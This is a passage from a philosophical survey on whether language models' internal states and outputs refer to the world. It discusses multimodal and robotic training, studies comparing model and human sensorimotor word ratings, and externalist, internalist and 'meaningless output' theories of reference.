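| that cup (pointing to one in view) | no | only by taking up another speaker's reference |

"Red" is incomplete in both columns for a reason philosophers usually illustrate with Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can learn how red relates to other colours and use the word correctly, but she doesn't know what red looks like. The row for Obama matters more for the grounding problem. A thinker with no input has no causal connection to him, but Chalmers thinks reading about him is enough to supply one. If so, some contents require sensory input beyond language, but a state can be about a particular person without it.

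### Judging systems by their training

Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise think that images and bodies are unnecessary for content about the world, and add that they are not sufficient. A picture reaches a network as a grid of numbers, and they say the network needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in those numbers. They therefore judge each system by what its training selected.

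OpenAI's CLIP (2021) has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for captions. It is trained on batches of captioned pictures. A batch of three, for example, has nine possible picture-caption pairs, and training adjusts both networks so that the three correct pairs get similar vectors and the six wrong ones get dissimilar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this connects representations of words to representations of images, but they doubt that it connects either to the world. The training has no clear standard of success beyond matching, and they see no obvious pressure to track anything that matching doesn't require.

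The same is true of next-token prediction, yet they argue that prediction can favour states that track the hidden causes of a text. That argument seems to apply at least as well to CLIP. An intermediate state for the weather would be as efficient for matching photographs to captions as it was for predicting the weather diary. Two sentences in a diary may also share a favourite phrase or a mood, whereas a photograph and its caption have little in common except their subject. A photograph would also still show wet streets if a diarist lied about the rain.

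Coelho Mollo and Millière could point out that they restrict the argument about prediction to domains with strict rules, such as Othello, and that photographs on the web follow no such rules. CLIP can also use shortcuts to match images with captions. If no caption in the batch has a horse chasing a dog, it can match a picture of a dog chasing a horse to the right caption without representing which animal is in front. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that this kind of training teaches a model much less about sentence structure than training on text does. Captions can also be wrong. If most people call alpacas llamas, CLIP will do better at matching by making the same mistake.

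These are reasons to expect CLIP's content to be coarse and sometimes hard to distinguish from what people write in captions. Ordinary text prediction has similar problems, so it would be more consistent to treat both as possible sources of worldly content in some domains and doubtful ones in general. Coelho Mollo and Millière's description of CLIP's case as "doubtful" fits this view. But they also conclude that CLIP lacks the kind of learning process that could supply worldly functions, which is hard to reconcile with what they say about prediction.

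Other systems add pictures to a language model that has already been trained. In DeepMind's Flamingo, for example, the language model's parameters stay fixed while training adjusts the parts that connect it to an image network. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model keeps whatever content about the world it got from text and gains none from the pictures.

Google's SayCan does something similar with a robot. If someone asks for help with a spilled drink, the language model breaks the request into simple actions, such as finding a sponge and picking it up, and separate software moves the robot. The language model is not trained on the robot's successes or failures, so on this account the robot adds nothing to what the model's vectors are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say in their conclusion that systems like SayCan fail to acquire grounded states. That claim is too strong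 by their own standards, because the language model's vectors could still be about the world as a result of its earlier training.

Cojocariu, who requires a live connection to things, might judge the robot more favourably if its camera constantly updated the language model's input. The model's activations would then change whenever someone moved the sponge, even though no training had selected them for tracking sponges.

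Vision-language-action models, such as Google's RT-2 and Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, also build on models trained on text and images. Further training teaches them to turn camera images and a person's request into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training can select internal states because they carry information about, say, the position of a cup. An error would then be easy to identify, because the gripper would close on empty air.

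How training measures success matters. Many of these models learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so training compares their movements with the recording and does not check whether they pick up the cup. Success still shapes what they learn, but only because people usually choose to record successful attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewards a robot for moving the cup is a clearer case of learning from success.

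Either way, practice with cups selects for states about cups. It could also let a model represent *that* cup, one nobody has described. This is the one kind of content in Chalmers's table that a model can only borrow if it has language alone. But the practice has no obvious effect on the model's vector for uranium. Harnad would probably see it as a start, since he thinks only some words need direct grounding.

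### Comparing models with people

If language lacks something that the senses provide, models trained on text should differ from people most on sensory matters. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models rated 4,442 English words (5,553 for some questions) on 18 dimensions, and the researchers compared their ratings with those from two large surveys of people. Six dimensions measured how much people experience a thing through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a given part of the body. The other seven covered properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as valence (how good or bad something is) and imageability (how easy it is to imagine). The models kept answering that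 they had no body, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead of what "you" experience.

The table gives some of the rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 means both put the words in the same order and 0 means there is no relation. Several come from the preprint *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023).

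| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so the researchers tested whether each model differed more from individual people than people differed from each other. They found no evidence of a larger difference in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. All six of those sensory and bodily comparisons involved GPT-4.

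GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images improved most on dimensions closely related to sight in people's own ratings. This relation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. A general improvement would not obviously favour visual dimensions, so the pattern is some evidence that images helped. But the companies changed much else between these models and disclosed little of it. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to confirm that sensory features remain difficult for language models, but DeepSeek-V3 is text-only, so the result also suggests that GPT-4 could have reached the same level without images.

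A fairer test compares a language model with a version of it further trained on images. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, giving both models in each pair the same text and no pictures. They used each model's attention patterns to predict the brain activity and eye movements of 52 people reading 148 sentences. Image training made no overall difference to the predictions of brain activity. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, however, the image-trained versions were slightly better at predicting when readers looked back at earlier words, and they predicted brain activity relatively better for more visual sentences. The third pair, in which developers had adjusted the original language model only lightly, showed neither effect. Three pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that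 pictures affect how a model processes text only if training substantially changes the language model itself.

Poor ratings may also reflect how a model answers more than what it has learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight initially correlated at −0.08 with people's, although the model can process images. The researchers fine-tuned it on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and bodily dimensions, and the lowest, for taste, was 0.56. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also improved the English ones. Since the training included only words and numbers, and the test words were new, the model must already have had much of the information needed to rate them.

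Some of that information could have come from pictures in GPT-4o-mini's original training, but much may have come from text. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that if language already carries rich sensory information, the distinction between linguistic and bodily knowledge becomes less clear.

Newer models still differ from people when the question is more open-ended. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories (sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and verbal association) and checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. No model had an average correlation with people above 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two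 groups of people. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and neither size nor image training closed the gap. But when the researchers asked for ratings directly, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models evidently have much of this information but do not use it for the same words as people.

### Rich content and reference

The comparisons measure how closely a model's information about things resembles an ordinary person's. A low correlation on smell suggests that a model has little information about how flowers smell, but someone born without a sense of smell can still think about flowers. Low correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model's vectors are not about the world.

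High correlations with human ratings don't show that a model's states are about flowers. The ratings record how people answer a survey, and fine-tuning on them rewards a model for predicting those answers. On a teleosemantic view, the states that fine-tuning selects may be about what people report of flowers rather than flowers themselves.

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes that if researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This standard is reasonable for the paper's question of whether language models are good models of the human mind. It would not work for reference because, as Putnam and Chalmers agree, physically identical language users on Earth and Twin Earth could refer to different liquids.

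It is easy to confuse referring to a colour with having a rich understanding of it. A system that had only read about red might still refer to the colour of tomatoes by relying on how other people use the word, as Mary does in her room, but it would not understand how tomatoes look. Training on photographs would not necessarily provide this understanding. Chalmers thinks it may require sensory experience, and it is far from obvious that a model has any when it processes an image.

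## Reference passed on through language

A chatbot's answer could be about a city even if none of the chatbot's vectors were. People have used the name "Paris" for the French capital for centuries, and several philosophers think this history is enough to make the word refer to the city when a chatbot prints it.

### How names keep their reference

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever best fits the description a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that this view fails when speakers are ignorant or mistaken. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher.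 It was actually Kurt Gödel who proved it, so the only description she associates with "Peano" fits Gödel. The description view therefore implies that she has said something true about Gödel, when she has said something false about Peano.

Kripke used a causal chain to explain how a speaker can refer to a person without knowing anything true about them. Parents name a child, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the end of the chain refers to the person the parents named. Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as whoever passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they start a new chain.

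Hilary Putnam described a related "division of linguistic labour" for ordinary nouns. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell them apart. Kripke's and Putnam's theories are forms of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

### Do language models join the chain?

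Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply externalism to language models, arguing that a model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", not bare shapes. Lucy can refer to Peano after reading one bad web page, so a model trained on thousands of pages about him seems to need neither acquaintance with him nor true beliefs about him to refer to him. The same reasoning applies to Bender and Koller's octopus, since the islanders' messages already have such histories.

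This leaves open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the way Lucy does. Kripke's theory also requires an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that few speakers could put such an intention into words, so it must be very undemanding, perhaps only a general intention to be part of the community. They admit that they see no clear argument that models can have even this intention, or that they can't.

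Millière and Buckner point out another assumption, that a model's outputs are instances of the same words people use, although the model works with tokens that often don't match words. This problem seems less serious, because a person who types "Peano" one letter at a time still produces the name, and a model that assembles it from two fragments could do the same.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, draws on work about contrastive explanation to argue that a word's history does not generally ground its reference. The setting of the railway points can explain why a train went to Lyon rather than Marseille, but not what made the train move. Similarly, the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than Putnam's XYZ without explaining what makes it refer at all. If so, showing that a model's words have the right history would not be enough to show that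 they refer. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. Internalists think a word's meaning comes from concepts in the speaker's mind, so they have little reason to accept the starting point of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument.

### What the model has to contribute

Externalists who think that models' words refer disagree about what the model must be like. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states, at least of the human kind, and asks only what their words refer to, not what a speaker might mean by them. In Kripke's account, a speaker's intention is supposed to ensure that they continue the existing use of a name. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch replaces this intention with the model's design, since developers build models to reproduce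 patterns of existing use. A random letter generator could also produce "Kripke was a philosopher", but Koch denies that this would be a sentence of English. He extends the argument from names to other words, including those for natural kinds, such as "water".

Other philosophers have challenged Koch's use of causal chains. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) denies that a chatbot's uses of names belong to human chains of communication. But he thinks its outputs can be true or false, and that they have a derivative kind of reference that depends on the intentions behind the chatbot's design. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green (2025) considers Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and prefers an account inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied the acts people perform in speaking. Koch (2025) defends the Kripkean approach against Green's alternative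 in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*.

Jessica Pepp (2025) goes further than Koch and requires neither an intention nor a substitute for one. Millière and Buckner report that she draws on cases of involuntary reference and on children's use of language to conclude that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a word's reference. Kripke's aardvark is less of a problem for her than it may seem, because its owner leaves the old chain by deciding to reuse the name. This shows that an intention can break a chain, but not that every speaker needs one to continue it. A less welcome consequence of her view is that a parrot trained to repeat "Napoleon" may also refer to him.

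Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's internal states the functions that mental content requires, but he thinks the model's outputs can still be meaningful. He argues for judging the outputs by theories of what it takes to use a word of an existing language, not by theories of mental content, and he applies two such theories, by Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan.

Evans thought that the intention Kripke described, to use a name as others do, was not enough to preserve its reference. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, presumably with that intention. Evans proposed that each name has a naming practice, a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and can add to this information, while consumers, such as everyone who uses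 the name "Aristotle" today, only draw on it.

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use. Their answers show that they have stored the relevant information, and even fairly early models did well at identifying whether a name in a text belonged to a person, a place or an organisation. Evans also required speakers to show that they intended to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which of several practices they were following. Grindrod suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle this instead.

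Millikan's theory requires less of the speaker. Words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers, and a particular use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps explain why the word was reproduced on that occasion. The function of "Paris" helps explain why a language model produces the word, because training makes the model sensitive to the conditions in which people use it. It doesn't help explain why an ant happens to trace "Paris" in the sand. Grindrod excludes a simple program that picks each word using only the previous one, arguing that its analysis of word use is too shallow. But the function of "Paris" also helps explain that program's word counts, so the difference between the program and a language model seems to be one of degree.

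### A name the model coins

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses. On this view, a model's text is meaningful only because its meaning derives from text that people wrote. One objection is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that even new sentences can get their meaning from the original text, and they start their argument with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it.

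Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Suppose a chatbot draws a castle out of keyboard characters, calls the left tower "Bramblewick", and later prints "Bramblewick has no windows". This seems to be a true or false statement about that tower, but nobody has used the name for it before. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. It affects each account differently:

| Source of reference | What a model needs for "Paris" | Difficulty with "Bramblewick" |
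|---|---|---|
| Community membership | a place in the community, perhaps with a minimal intention | the community has never used the name |
| Design | training that continues existing use | there is no existing use |
| Repetition | a source to repeat | there is no source |
| Naming practice | information that goes back to producers | the model would have to be a producer |
| Linguistic function | sensitivity to why people use the word | the name has not yet been useful to anyone |

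Lederman and Mahowald's solution relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the best explanation of its behaviour. On this view, the chatbot's consistent use of "Bramblewick" is evidence that it intends to refer to the tower. They think even someone only partly confident in interpretationism should count this use as evidence of intentions. Pepp suggests something more primitive, an ability, independent of language, to have a particular object in mind. A model might have this ability through processing its input and output.

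A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the new name inherits its reference indirectly. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name with a description, and the words in "the left tower" already have public meanings. "Let's call it" is a conventional way to introduce a name. So a reader who knows these conventions will know what "Bramblewick" names even if the model intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald think that extending bibliotechnism to such cases makes it more complicated and less predictive than attributing intentions. The indirect account also has trouble if the chatbot never introduces the name explicitly. In either case, something inside the model must explain why it keeps using the name for the same tower, though this could be a state that links the name to the tower without being an intention.

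### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these routes to reference. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes, and that language models cannot plausibly have these. On their view, even "Paris is the capital of France" has no literal meaning when a chatbot produces it.

Their case for the first premise starts with ambiguity. Sita sees an object stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge her statement false, so the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended and not on the most natural interpretation. Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer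 to either woman.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which language she is speaking. On their view, this intention can be implicit rather than conscious, and an implicit intention consists in her thought explaining what she says.

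The examples support a weaker conclusion than the first premise. If nothing determines which bat a chatbot's sentence is about, the sentence has two possible meanings rather than none. Context may also do more to determine meaning than Sita's case suggests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that a speaker in Toronto can't use "boot" for part of a car if she has no reason to expect her listeners to understand. As for the general argument, Grindrod cites Emma Borg's suggestion that people may need intentions to establish a convention but not each time they follow it.

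Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by appealing to how models work. Tokenizers split text without regard to meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment. Training rewards predicting tokens, even in fine-tuning. Models also choose each token partly at random, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question. The same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and they argue that it has no way to represent which kind of data it is processing.

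The claim about "bat" is true of the embedding table but not of the activations, which will differ depending on whether the preceding paragraph is about caves or cricket. The point about training is open to the charge of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model does nothing but predict tokens from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting them. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea observes that a description of the brain as firing neurons would not mention intentions either, yet people have them. A low-level description of a model that doesn't mention intentions is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, though this doesn't show that models have intentions.

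Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that an implicit intention requires a thought that explains the words. The experiment that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" showed that an internal state can help explain a model's words, but not whether that state was about Texas or only about text. Someone who accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution to the vector grounding problem therefore has a reason to doubt the second premise, though having a state about Texas may not amount to intending to communicate something about it.

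Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against derived meaning. Suppose a community wrote exactly the same text as English speakers but meant very different things by it. A model trained on that text would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that a model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy of a page whatever its words meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies of meaningful texts are meaningful. Insensitivity to meaning therefore doesn't disqualify the model's outputs from being meaningful. Their better objection is that a model produces new texts instead of copying existing ones, and it is less clear that new combinations of words preserve what the original writers meant.

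### Why meaningless text could still be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may print that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that interpretation answers her question and is likely to teach her something. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, which an ant's accidental trail in the sand can also have. Mallory similarly describes using a chatbot as a helpful kind of make-believe.

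This explains how a reader chooses an interpretation, but not why the sentence so often turns out to be true on that interpretation, when people rarely learn about animals from ants' trails. The obvious explanation is that the chatbot's training text includes what people wrote to inform one another about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, and they say they don't disagree with Lederman and Mahowald if derived meaning is just ersatz meaning. The remaining disagreement affects how people can rely on chatbots, because an output that asserts nothing cannot be testimony. Hattiangadi and Schoubye acknowledge that they then need another account of how readers gain knowledge from it.

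### Can words and vectors come apart?

If words inherit reference from a public language, a model's outputs can refer to things even when its internal states do not. An n-gram model can be a table of word counts with no learned vectors, but by Lederman and Mahowald's argument its sentences can still have derived meaning. Grindrod similarly accepts that language models produce meaningful outputs but have no mental content. The history that links the word "Paris" to the city is therefore not evidence that any activation represents the city.

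Suppose a robot has an internal state whose function is to track cups, and it prints the arbitrary code "QX7" whenever that state is active. The state is about cups, but "QX7" is not a word in any public language. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that the output is about cups because of the state that caused it. This is plausible, but the code would then have a different kind of meaning from the English word "cup".

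A model's words and vectors could also have conflicting contents. A model might have a state for capitals that are not their country's largest city, and apply the word "capital" only to cities that activate it. If it then prints "Paris is not a capital", the state could be accurate, since Paris is France's largest city, while the English sentence is false. Similarly, when people misunderstand a word they use, we normally hold them to its public meaning. The public meaning is usually what matters to a chatbot's users, but the content of the state would be more useful for predicting the chatbot's next mistake.

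Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest applying the causal approach inside an AI system. On their principle, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain it, a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The information can be mostly false, as Lucy's is about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's vector for the name, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to assigning one referent to each row of the embedding table. It has less force for activations, which can combine the name with information about the customer.

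### Referential profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to combine inherited reference with an account of what happens inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe representations as hooking onto things, and Rhee thinks this encourages people to picture reference as a line from one word to one object. He prefers to speak of a referential profile, an organised set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that directs a word or a longer passage towards something. The profile for Paris includes that it is the capital of France, that it is home to the Louvre, and that it is different from Paris, Texas. People build such profiles partly from perception and memory. On Rhee's account, a model can have only a derivative version, which it gets through a causal chain running from the world through human practice, language, training data and parameters to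 activations.

Rhee explains the last steps with the calculation that produces the next token. The model gives each candidate token v a score,

z_v = h · e_v + b_v

where h is the activation at the last layer, e_v is an output vector for the token and b_v is a constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities. In training, the pressure on each score is the difference between the target, which is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the rest, and the probability p_v that the model gave it. Suppose that after "The Louvre is in" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "London" 0.3 and "Texas" 0.2. If the next word is "Paris", the pressures are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Each example therefore adjusts "Paris" relative to its competitors. Over many contexts, this spreads the distinctions that make up a profile across the model's parameters.

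Rhee argues that profiles become stable and affect behaviour, citing a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it steered the model's answers towards the bridge. The bridge's name consists of several tokens, so Rhee concludes that the model had combined them into something like a representation of a single entity.

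The experiment shows that the model used the feature, but the result would have been the same if the feature represented a topic that people write about. A model could also have an equally stable profile for a city in Middle-earth, so stability can't be what connects a profile to a real place. Rhee agrees that reference comes from human practice, not from the mathematics, so his account still depends on the causal chain.

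Profiles are more helpful in explaining which of several things a word refers to on a particular occasion. Koch's and Grindrod's accounts are least complete on this question, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only a speaker's intention can settle it. The history of the name "Paris" connects it to both the French capital and the town in Texas. If a chatbot has been discussing Texas, its activations may select the town's profile before it prints the name. Researchers could test this by replacing the activations that distinguish the two places and checking whether the rest of the answer switches to the other place.
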